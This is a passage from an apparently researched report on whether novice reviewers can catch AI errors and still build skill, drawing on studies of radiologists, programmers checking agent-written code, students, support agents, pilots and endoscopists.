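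The novices did well, but the test favored them. The researchers chose scans on which the tool had raised false alarms or made correct detections, and did not set out to include aneurysms it had missed. Many of the readers trusted that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, and showed little concern about what it might overlook. The Nottingham mammogram experiment suggests that they would have been most at risk of error on scans where the tool had missed an aneurysm.

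Skill accounted for more of the gap in an online experiment with 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed each participant X-rays from three examinations of arms or hands, drawn from a pool of 21. Participants first judged whether an abnormality was present. They then saw a heatmap of the areas the AI had used, followed by its verdict, and could change their minds. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

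On the examinations that the AI got wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0 to 49.4 percent after they saw its output, and the qualified radiographers' fell from 68.6 to 64.3 percent. The gap between the groups grew from 9.6 to 14.9 points, so about two-thirds of the final gap was there beforehand. The students reported changing their minds after seeing the AI's result 33 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for the radiographers. These figures are rough. Many participants looked at the images on their phones, and the differences in accuracy between the two groups were not statistically significant.

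They still show how a replacement could look good on average but do badly when the AI is wrong. When the AI was right, students who had seen its output scored 57.3 percent, while qualified radiographers who had not seen it scored 50.5 percent. When it was wrong, the students scored 49.4 percent and the radiographers 68.6 percent. If those four figures held for other tools, students with AI would score higher on average than qualified staff without it once the tool was right more than about 74 percent of the time, but they would still score about 19 points lower on the cases where it was wrong.

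In one experiment, a few years of specialist training made most of the difference in how easily AI errors misled radiology residents. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. About half the estimates were deliberately wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points. Ten residents were in their first three years. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a dedicated period of work in breast imaging.

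The early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77.3 percent of cases with a good AI estimate and 45.3 percent with a bad one. The advanced residents scored 90.7 and 89.3 percent. When a case was cancer and the AI rated the risk too low, the early-stage residents got the next step right only 48 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent when the estimate was good. On a five-point scale, the advanced residents' median confidence in the AI's estimates dropped from 5 for the good ones to 1 for the bad ones, but the early-stage residents' dropped only from 4 to 3.

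This is mildly encouraging for an oversight body, because it suggests that a novice may not need 15 years to become useful as a check. But the advanced residents had both more years and the specialist training, so we can't tell from the experiment which helped. They also worked from someone else's written descriptions of the images, and many of the wrong estimates were far off, so smaller errors might have fooled them too. The AI didn't cause every mistake by the early-stage residents, who put only 44 percent of the cancers in the right BI-RADS group even when its estimate was good.

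### Checking work that an AI agent has done

In all of these experiments, the AI offered an opinion on a case that the person could see. With an AI agent, the reviewer receives a finished product instead. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well people oversee that kind of work. Each of the 36 participants had an agent write six short pieces of Python code. Two were correct, two contained an error that made an automatic check fail, and two contained a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers told participants in advance that the check covered only basic functions.

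Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. Beginners fixed 16.7 percent, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent. The correlation between programming proficiency and success was modest (0.34), and it rests on six beginners and seven advanced programmers who rated their own proficiency. People who often handed long tasks to an AI agent were not measurably better at catching its mistakes than people who rarely did. Sánchez points to a similar result in medicine, where wrong advice from a model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. So an oversight body that hires people for their fluency with AI tools shouldn't assume that those people can supervise the tools.

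Participants did some checking beyond the automatic test in 65 of the 71 failures, so most were not due to laziness. One task shows why this checking often wasn't enough. The agent had to write code that added up a member's charges and subtracted refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal the error, and a test with a canceled charge would miss it. A participant had to spot the mistake in the code or think to test whether a charge and an equal refund gave a balance of zero.

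Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the checking broke down:

- In 6 cases, participants relied on the automatic check alone.
- In 23 cases, they did only general checks, such as rerunning an example.
- In 5 cases, they tested for a specific problem, but not the one that was there.
- In 5 cases, they produced a result that exposed the defect and did not realize what it meant.
- In 4 cases, they recognized the defect but failed to fix it.

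The largest group didn't know what to look for. That fits Klein's account of expertise, in which people notice that something is missing because experience has taught them what to expect. A novice can follow a checklist that includes testing the code, but still has to work out which test could prove the code wrong.

Participants also had little idea that they had failed. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it. A manager will therefore learn little by asking novices whether they are sure about a file. Time was a better sign, since participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself.

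Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task on which the automatic check had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This could mean that a single success is enough to relax people's attention, which would make rare errors harder to catch. However, only six participants were in the second group, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates ranging from 8 percent on the hardest defect to 75 percent on the easiest.

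Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied how people handled an error that an AI agent tended to make without prompting. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left. The agent usually invented a measure of leaving from some of the variables and then predicted it from the same variables, so the model appeared to be more than 90 percent accurate even though it could not show who would leave.

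Of the 15 participants who produced a working model, 11 had this flaw in it, and none of the 11 noticed. The flaw affected 7 of the 9 novices and 4 of the 6 experts, but with such small groups, 78 and 67 percent are practically the same. Expertise was based on participants' own reports of their experience and confidence in data science. Only two participants showed that they understood the problem, and both were data scientists who had worked closely through the task themselves. Some other experts handed nearly everything to the agent, and three of the eight experts could answer none of the questions about what they had built.

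Expertise seems to help only if people use it, which takes time. Participants who understood their model well had completed 30 percent of the task on average, compared with 76 percent for those who understood little. Two designers with no background in the field handed in complete work but could explain none of it. An oversight body that judges its staff by files closed per month would reward reviewers who work this way.

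Seven of the twelve novices also overestimated how much control they keep when they work with an agent, and none underestimated it. Participants rated their own control before the session, and the researchers then rated what they did. The experts' self-ratings were close to the researchers' ratings on average. The researchers describe their findings as hypotheses because the sample was small and came from one company. But the error arose naturally in a realistic task, which is an advantage over the experiments with planted errors.

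### Noticing an error and acting on it

A reviewer can suspect that the AI is wrong and still not act on it. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured suspicion and action separately. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 instructional videos on ten qualities, using a scale from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then saw an AI system's score and reasons for each item, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and their analysis covers 26 of these planted errors.

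The experts clearly disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct AI scores. They caught 29 percent of the errors that were off by two points and 55 percent of those off by four. But they revised their ratings at about the same rate whether the AI was wrong (21 percent) or right (17 percent). Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad output without changing their rating.

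The experts in this experiment had already formed their own judgment, and they were often right not to change it because of an AI score they did not believe. Doing nothing keeps the human judgment on record if the reviewer wrote it down before seeing the AI's, but it lets an error through if the reviewer is editing a finding the AI drafted. An oversight body that starts from AI drafts therefore depends on people acting on their doubts, and some won't. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it.

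The AI also flagged errors that the experts had missed. For example, it flagged a video on cell division for placing the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. When working alone, all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The experiment had no novice group, so it doesn't show whether veterans are more willing than novices to act on a doubt.

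Replacing a colleague with an AI can make the remaining reviewer more critical without improving the result. Many breast-screening programs have two readers examine each image in turn. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision if that opinion came from an AI rather than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8 percent, compared with 85.0), because it raised more false alarms at the setting the researchers had chosen.

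### Whether experience predicts who gains from AI

The largest experiment on this subject seems to contradict the others. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analyzed 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 conditions on chest X-rays, with and without AI. Neither years of experience, specializing in chest imaging, nor previous use of AI tools predicted whose estimates improved with AI. When the researchers combined all three to pick the half of the group that should gain more, that half improved by 0.07 points on a 100-point scale and the other half by 0.09.

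Skill measured directly did not predict the gain from AI either. Yu and colleagues show why earlier work may have found that it did. A radiologist who has bad luck on some cases when working alone will probably do better on them the second time, with or without help, so weak readers appear to gain from AI. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on the same cases, the two were strongly correlated, but the correlation was no longer significant when they used separate cases for each. Any organization that tests its own staff with and without AI could make the same mistake.

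Other researchers have found that less experienced readers benefit more from AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, included 13 studies with results for individual readers, and several of them showed this pattern. The kind of luck that Yu and colleagues describe would not explain it, because the review grouped readers by years of practice, not by score. But many of the groups had only one reader, so the result is unreliable. According to Health Imaging's *'Too many cooks in the kitchen'*, a follow-up paper in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* broadly agreed with Yu's work and described AI as both a help and a hindrance to radiologists.

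Yu and colleagues measured who improves with AI, while the planted-error experiments measured who catches its errors, so the results conflict less than they appear to. If AI raises a veteran's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent and a novice's from 70 to 75, experience doesn't predict the gain, but the veteran is still more accurate. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern for skill, with radiologists who were more accurate without AI generally remaining more accurate with it.

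Most of the AI's advice in their data was also good. In 176,130 judgments the AI was within 20 points of the truth, and the radiologists' error fell by about 0.7 points on average. The AI was off by more than 80 points in only 371 judgments, and in those the radiologists' error grew by 16.8 points. The comparison by experience combines good and bad advice, so it can't show whether veterans were better at resisting the few very bad predictions. Similarly, AI support improved overall results in a large Swedish mammography trial that Sánchez reviews, but that improvement doesn't show who would catch the tool's mistakes.

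Yu and colleagues give a good reason to test reviewers rather than rely on their length of service. They split the radiologists at six years of experience and found no difference, while experiments that compared beginners with specialists found large differences. Experience may matter a great deal in the first few years of a specialty and much less after that. If so, an oversight body would lose more by replacing a six-year reviewer with a beginner than by replacing a twenty-year reviewer with a six-year one.

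### Comparing people is not the same as following a team

All of these experiments compare different people over a few sessions at most. None follows a team before and after its veterans leave, so they can't show how review quality changes when an organization replaces its staff.

Experience may not be the reason for the differences between novices and veterans in these experiments. People who stay in a specialty for 15 years may have been better at it from the beginning, since those who struggled had more reason to leave. Most of the veterans also learned their work before AI tools were common. Today's novices might reach the same level after as many years, but they might not if the tools do the work that would have taught them.

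The participants also worked alone. A novice in a real team can show a strange result to a colleague, as Kelsey did at the FDA, so the team's catch rate may be much higher than any one member's. Replacing one veteran in ten would leave this help in place, but replacing nine in ten would remove most of it. An experiment on individuals would give the same catch rate for the novices in both cases.

On the other hand, people may learn a tool's weaknesses as they use it. In the programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three solutions before they started the next three. The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the increase. Most organizations also can't give such feedback, because they don't know which past files contained errors.

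## Trials of how novices learn when AI does part of the work

Novices who miss an AI tool's errors in their first year may catch them later if the job teaches them how. Researchers can test whether novices still learn when AI does part of the work by having some people practice with AI and others without it, then comparing how well both groups perform without AI.

In this kind of practice, AI acts as a substitute when it does the part of the task that would have taught the novice something, and as a teacher when it helps the novice do that part. The same chatbot can fill either role. A junior reviewer uses it as a substitute if she asks it to draft the objections to a drug application, and as a teacher if she drafts them herself and then asks it what she has overlooked.

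### Programmers learning an unfamiliar tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave an AI assistant to a random half of 52 programmers. All of them had used Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short pieces of code with Trio. One was a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other fetched records and handled missing ones. Both groups had instructions and could search the web. The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could see a participant's code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked.

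Everyone then took a quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and finding errors. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellows program supported the research. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but the gap is substantial either way. The AI group had finished the task only about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance.

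The gap was widest on questions about diagnosing errors, the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and found a likely reason. The median participant without AI ran into three errors while coding, and the median participant with AI ran into one. Many errors were typing mistakes that taught little, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio runs functions, and participants working alone had to learn how the library worked to get past them. The AI group got less of this practice. The researchers had not planned the breakdown by question type, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

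The participants were new to Trio but not to programming. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. An oversight body might therefore see the same effect in experienced engineers who are new to review.

### Six ways of using the same assistant

Averages hide large differences within the AI group. Shen and Tamkin sorted its members by how they had used the assistant:

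| How participants used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and pasted in the result | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
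| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 percent, as good as the group without AI, while the 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33 percent. So access to the assistant did not by itself prevent learning. Spending more time on the task didn't guarantee learning either, since the people who kept asking the AI to fix their code took the longest and scored the lowest. Typing out the AI's code by hand had no clear benefit over pasting it.

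Participants who asked only about concepts took no longer than those who worked alone, who needed about 25 minutes. This gives employers some reason to have juniors use AI this way, but participants chose their own approach, and people who grasp new ideas quickly may be more likely to ask about concepts. Anthropic also warns in its summary that the analysis does not show that the approach caused the scores. Each row covers only two to seven people, so one unusual participant can change an average a good deal.

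Telling people to practice without AI may not be enough. In two early pilots that Shen and Tamkin ran on another recruitment platform, some participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the first pilot 35 percent did, and in the second about 25 percent did despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to change platforms and check screen recordings to get a comparison group that worked without AI.

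### A tutor that gives hints instead of answers

To test whether the way people use AI affects their learning, researchers have to assign them to different ways of using it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. During mathematics practice, some students had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 that would solve problems on request, others had a version that gave hints but not the answer, and a third group had only their books and notes. All of them then took an exam without AI.

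During practice sessions, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor version scored 127 percent higher. A class that would have scored 30 out of 100 without AI would score about 44 with the chatbot and 68 with the tutor version. On the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had AI, which would turn a score of 30 into about 25. The tutor version largely removed this harm.

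But the tutor group did not do noticeably better on the exam than students who had practiced without AI, even though its practice scores had more than doubled. A supervisor who saw only the practice work would have thought these students were far ahead. A supervisor could also overestimate a junior whose AI-assisted reports improve month after month.

The two chatbots also differed in accuracy. The researchers had given the tutor version the correct solution to each problem and advice from teachers about common mistakes, while the ordinary chatbot often got the mathematics wrong. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of withholding answers from the benefit of accuracy.

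### Customer-support agents during outages

Some workers do seem to learn from an AI that offers answers. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) analyzed the chats of 5,172 agents who gave technical support to small American businesses, mostly from offices in the Philippines. The AI tool suggested replies during chats, and agents could use, edit or ignore them. Its developer had trained it on past conversations, with those from top performers marked, so that its suggestions would reflect habits that are hard to write down, such as asking good questions before diagnosing the problem.

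The company introduced the tool gradually because only two people ran the training sessions, the budget covered a limited number of licenses, and managers avoided training a whole team at once so that customers wouldn't have to wait. On an average team, 5 percent of agents had access in October 2020 and about 70 percent in January 2021. The researchers could therefore compare how agents' work changed after they got the tool with how it changed over the same months for agents who didn't have it yet. Managers decided who went first, so the comparison is less convincing than random assignment would have been. Agents who eventually got the tool were already resolving 2.0 problems an hour without it, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. Comparing changes instead of levels accounts for that head start, but would not correct for managers picking agents who were about to improve anyway.

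On average, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour with the tool. The working paper's original summary, which the National Bureau of Economic Research still carries, put the gain at nearly 14 percent. The least skilled and least experienced agents gained about 30 percent, and agents who had the tool and two months of experience did as well as agents who had worked more than six months without it. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

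The software sometimes failed, and these outages were close to a surprise test of how well agents worked without its suggestions. Agents still did better during outages than they had before they got the tool. The improvement was larger among those who had used it longer and, especially, those who had followed its suggestions closely.

In the programming trial, by contrast, the people who relied most on the AI learned the least. One likely reason for the difference is that a support agent decides many times a day whether to send a suggestion, and finds out during the same chat whether it helped. Managers also held weekly one-on-one feedback sessions with the agents. And the tool made no suggestion when it had too little training data for a situation, so agents still had to handle some problems without it.

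### Whether support calls resemble review

Support work resembles review in some ways. Chats lasted 40 minutes on average, and agents spent much of that time working out the cause of a problem from an incomplete description. The best agents asked more questions before deciding, as a good reviewer would. The AI helped most with relatively rare problems, probably because agents had little experience with them.

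The differences between customer support and review matter more for learning, though. A support agent usually hears at once from a customer whose software still doesn't work, but a reviewer rarely gets such quick feedback. Customers also want the agent to find the problem, while an applicant may prefer that the reviewer miss it. Finally, the support study mainly measured problems resolved per hour, and a reviewer could get through more files per hour simply by asking fewer questions.

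Even in customer service, speed and satisfaction can improve without better solutions. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but it detected no fall in the number of customers who came back for more help. So the outage results show that people can pick up good working habits from an AI trained on experts, but not that they learn to notice a danger nobody has pointed out.

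The support study also raises a problem for organizations that hope to keep their veterans' knowledge in an AI tool. The best agents increasingly followed the tool's suggestions, even though this made their conversations slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that future versions of the tool would then have fewer original answers from top performers to learn from.

### Residents taught with computer-aided diagnosis

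Reading medical images is closer to regulatory review, because the reader judges evidence and often gets no immediate feedback. In *The application of computer-aided diagnosis in Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 12 residents at a hospital in Ningbo, China, into three groups of four. After a day of teaching, each resident classified 50 breast ultrasound cases on the BI-RADS scale. Over the next month, the residents spent 20 hours studying 100 cases, and all three groups could see the pathology results, which showed whether a lump was cancer.

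One group studied alone, using an expert's written descriptions and classifications. Another used a computer-aided diagnosis system that measured features such as the shape and margin of each lump and suggested a category. An expert spent about three hours going through the cases with the last group, whose members studied by themselves for the other 17. The residents then classified 50 new cases:

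| How the residents studied | First test (out of 100) | Second test (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with an expert's written reports | 30 | 38 |
| With computer-aided diagnosis | 28 | 52 |
| With an expert in person | 32 | 54 |

The AI group almost matched the group with a human teacher. The result for the residents who studied alone may be just as relevant to an oversight body, because they worked from an expert's reports on the cases, much as a novice might work from a departing veteran's files. They improved by 8 points, while the residents who also had three hours with the expert improved by 22. This fits Polanyi's view that written instruction leaves a gap the pupil has to bridge, but with four people per group the evidence is very limited.

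Residents earned two marks for each case they classified as two senior doctors had, so a score of 52 also means that they still disagreed with those doctors on nearly half the cases. The AI system agreed well with the same two doctors, so the trial mostly shows that residents learned to classify as the doctors did. Lyu and colleagues do not say whether the AI group took the second test with the system switched off. If it was on, part of the group's gain may have come from help during the test.

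*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer trial at several hospitals, in which residents learned to assess thyroid nodules on ultrasound. Over 18 months, residents trained with AI and residents who received specialty training both became more accurate than those with conventional training. The Ningbo result is therefore less likely to be due to chance in one small group, but Li and colleagues describe the randomized training studies in their review as small and short.

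### What separates good results from bad ones

Novices still seem to learn when they have to think through the problem. The programmers who asked only about concepts wrote their own code and ran into their own errors, and the students whose tutor gave hints had to find the next step themselves. Feedback after an attempt also shows people which part of their reasoning was wrong, whereas people who see the answer first may never find out what they would have missed.

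But seeing the answer first is not always harmful. The two programmers who scored 86 percent had the AI write the code before they questioned it, and support agents saw a suggested reply before they wrote their own. A novice can learn from a finished answer by working out why it is right, but nothing in a normal working day forces anyone to do this, and a junior with a deadline has a good reason not to. A rule that juniors must attempt the task first is easier to enforce, because a supervisor can check that they wrote down a judgment before they saw the AI's output.

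The AI also has to be right, or the learner needs a way to find out when it is wrong. Shen and Tamkin's assistant could produce correct code for both tasks, and the Turkish tutor had the solutions. The Ningbo residents could compare the AI's opinion with the pathology result. A novice reviewing a new drug application has no such check, and could learn the AI's mistakes along with what it does well. Closed files with known outcomes would be safer for teaching than live ones.

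Some promising results come from tests that novices took with AI help. Li and colleagues cite RADHawk, a system that recommends relevant knowledge to trainee radiologists as they write reports. Trainees who used it finished each case 162 seconds faster and scored 14 percent higher on accuracy, but they still had the system during the test. In Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), the information scientist Kevin Crowston describes people in this position as "basically borrowing skills from the AI". The simplest way to separate what people have learned from what the AI adds is to test them twice. *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules* did this with 26 beginners, who took the same test after training, first alone and then with AI.

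### What short trials can't show about judgment

Shen and Tamkin's participants took the quiz minutes after they finished coding, so their scores may be a poor guide to what they would know a year later. *Is ultrasound training sustainable?*, a systematic review of how well health trainees retain ultrasound skills, lists several courses of a few hours or less whose trainees scored lower when tested again later. An early gap between people trained with and without AI could close as both groups forget, or widen if one group keeps practicing and the other keeps delegating.

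People who learn less from each task when they use AI might also make up for it by doing more tasks in the same time. In the programming trial, the AI group scored about three-quarters as high on the quiz as the other group. If the scores reflect what each task taught, AI users would have to do about a third more tasks to learn as much, but they worked only about 9 percent faster. This estimate is rough because participants knew some of the quiz material before the trial, and AI could save far more time on routine work. An organization that expects extra tasks to make up for lost practice can do the same calculation with its own figures.

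None of the tests measured the kind of judgment that Kelsey used in the thalidomide review. They covered narrower skills, such as understanding a software library or classifying lumps on 50 scans as an expert would. People develop judgment like hers by working on many cases and hearing colleagues discuss them. Shen and Tamkin note that they did not compare help from an AI with help from a person. A junior who asks a chatbot may get a better answer than a busy colleague would give, but won't hear how that colleague thinks about the case. In Ide's model, the loss occurs because fewer novices work with the best experts, and a good AI tutor would not reverse that.

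The tools have also changed since these studies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a system from 2020 and 2021. Shen and Tamkin's programmers had to type questions into a chat window, and thinking about what to ask may have taught them something. Agents that carry out a whole task need much less from the user, so Shen and Tamkin expect them to harm learning more. However, their participants received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as they could. People who need the skill for their careers may try harder to learn it.

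Evidence over longer periods has to come from workplaces. Lenharo describes one such study, which measured how experienced endoscopists performed without AI after they had begun using it. Li and colleagues propose following trainees into practice and testing them on new cases without AI, with checks six to twelve months after training ends. They would also record how often trainees overrule the AI when it is wrong. Few oversight bodies could run such a trial alone. Shen and Tamkin needed 52 people to detect a large effect, so a body that hires ten novices a year would need about five years of recruits, or would have to pool recruits with other bodies.

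## Skill measurements in pilots and doctors who use automation

Researchers can test pilots and doctors who have used automation for years by switching it off and comparing their performance with earlier results or with that of colleagues who rely on automation less. Most of the pilots and doctors in these studies learned their work without automation, so the findings apply mainly to experienced reviewers who stay at an oversight body and start using AI. There are only a few such studies, and the two closest comparisons in medicine seem to contradict each other.

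### Airline pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the whole route and directs the plane from one point to the next. All 16 had learned to fly and navigate without one. A copilot working with the researchers carried out the pilots' requests but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

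The pilots' hand-eye skills were largely intact. When they approached the airport flying by hand, without the display that tells a pilot how to move the controls, they went off course in 1 of 48 assignments. They strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 7 of 48, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practiced flying by hand without the display. Speed control was worst with partial automation. While breaking off a landing, pilots missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when they steered by hand and automation set the thrust, but only 2 of 32 when they did both themselves.

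The pilots did much worse at navigating without the computer, and only one of the 16 completed the whole task without an error. Nearly all could still tune in an older radio beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read from the chart and said aloud. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six did not fly the published heading after breaking off the landing.

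Next, Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the system that would normally have warned the pilots, and then made instruments fail. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots took each step.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Left the assigned altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | Worked out the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
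| Heading indicator off | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but about a third did not check a faulty altimeter or heading indicator against the working ones in the same cockpit. All five pilots who did not check the altimeter left their assigned altitude. So did seven of the 11 who did check it, which suggests that some of them checked too late or did not act on what they found. In the airspeed failure, no instrument in the cockpit showed the correct airspeed, and half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times.

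Except during the failures, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time when the computer navigated, and 5 percent when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of .56, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one) and got more stall warnings (.76). With 16 pilots these figures are imprecise, and the true value of the first could be anywhere from about .1 to .8. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow along while the computer works, and lose them if they don't. But some pilots may concentrate less well than others, with or without a computer.

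The seven pilots who said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues think such training may cover a few familiar failures but not the general skill of working out what is wrong. Similarly, an oversight body that planted the same few errors every year might end up with staff who are good at finding only those errors.

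These pilots had not taken the same tests earlier in their careers, so the experiment can't show that they had become worse. Three of the 16 did not report much initial training in handling puzzling instrument readings, and may never have had the skill. The pilots were paid volunteers, and people who doubt their own flying may be less likely to volunteer.

### Which skills fade first

Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that did include an earlier measurement. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots until they were proficient, had them stop flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps remained, picturing the plane's position, doing mental calculations and recognizing abnormal situations.

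The 747 pilots showed the same pattern, although they had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year. They had the most trouble with the tasks that the computer had taken over. Together, the two experiments suggest that well-learned physical skills last longest, and that skills such as keeping track of what is happening and diagnosing problems need more frequent practice.

Review work consists almost entirely of the skills that fade sooner. Someone checking an AI summary of a clinical trial is much like a pilot with a faulty altimeter: one source is wrong, correct figures are available nearby, and no alarm sounds. The reviewer has to notice that something is wrong, choose another source to check, and work out which of the two to believe. The reviewer also has to keep track of earlier exchanges, for example when an applicant's answer in June depends on a question the agency asked in January.

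Reviewers have more time than pilots and can look up a procedure they have forgotten, so written instructions should prevent some of these errors. But the pilots also had the procedure on their charts, and the four who read out an altitude and then failed to descend to it had not forgotten it. A checklist helps only if the person using it is following the work closely enough to know when each step applies.

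### Recent practice and total experience

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand with only the basic instruments. They selected the pilots at random, which avoids the bias of relying on volunteers, and grouped them by rank (captain or first officer) and route (long-haul or short-haul). Long-haul crews, who make only a few flights a month and rely heavily on automation, flew less accurately than short-haul crews. Type of route predicted accuracy better than any other factor in the study. Recent practice mattered more than total flying hours, hours on the same type of aircraft or years since flight school.

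A related experiment with 57 pilots gives an idea of the size of the difference. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared two extreme groups:

| | Long-haul captains (27) | Short-haul first officers (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
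| Average years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Outside the limits for a licensing test | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

The captains had more than four times the experience but about a fifth of the recent practice, and they were more likely to fail. However, they were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier plane. The larger experiment is more convincing because it included captains and first officers on both kinds of route.

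The two studies used different standards, which may explain why these results look worse than those of the 747 pilots, whose hand-eye skills were mostly intact. Casner and colleagues counted a plane as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and colleagues applied the stricter limits of a licensing test. Pilots can lose some precision and still be skilled enough for an ordinary flight.

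The aviation results give an oversight body another reason not to judge unaided skill by years of service. A department head who last read a full file eight years ago may be out of practice, and so may a veteran who has spent those years approving other people's drafts. The results also support rules that require recent practice. But flying accurately by hand is a narrow skill, and neither experiment tested whether long experience helps people judge an unfamiliar problem. Such experience may still help an out-of-practice veteran know which questions to ask.

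### Experienced endoscopists in Poland

The medical study that has received the most attention is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The endoscopist looks for and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. AI tools can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

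Four Polish centers introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from about three months before the tool's introduction with 648 from about three months after it, all done without AI. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. If the patients were comparable, the doctors missed adenomas in about one in five of the people in whom they would previously have found them.

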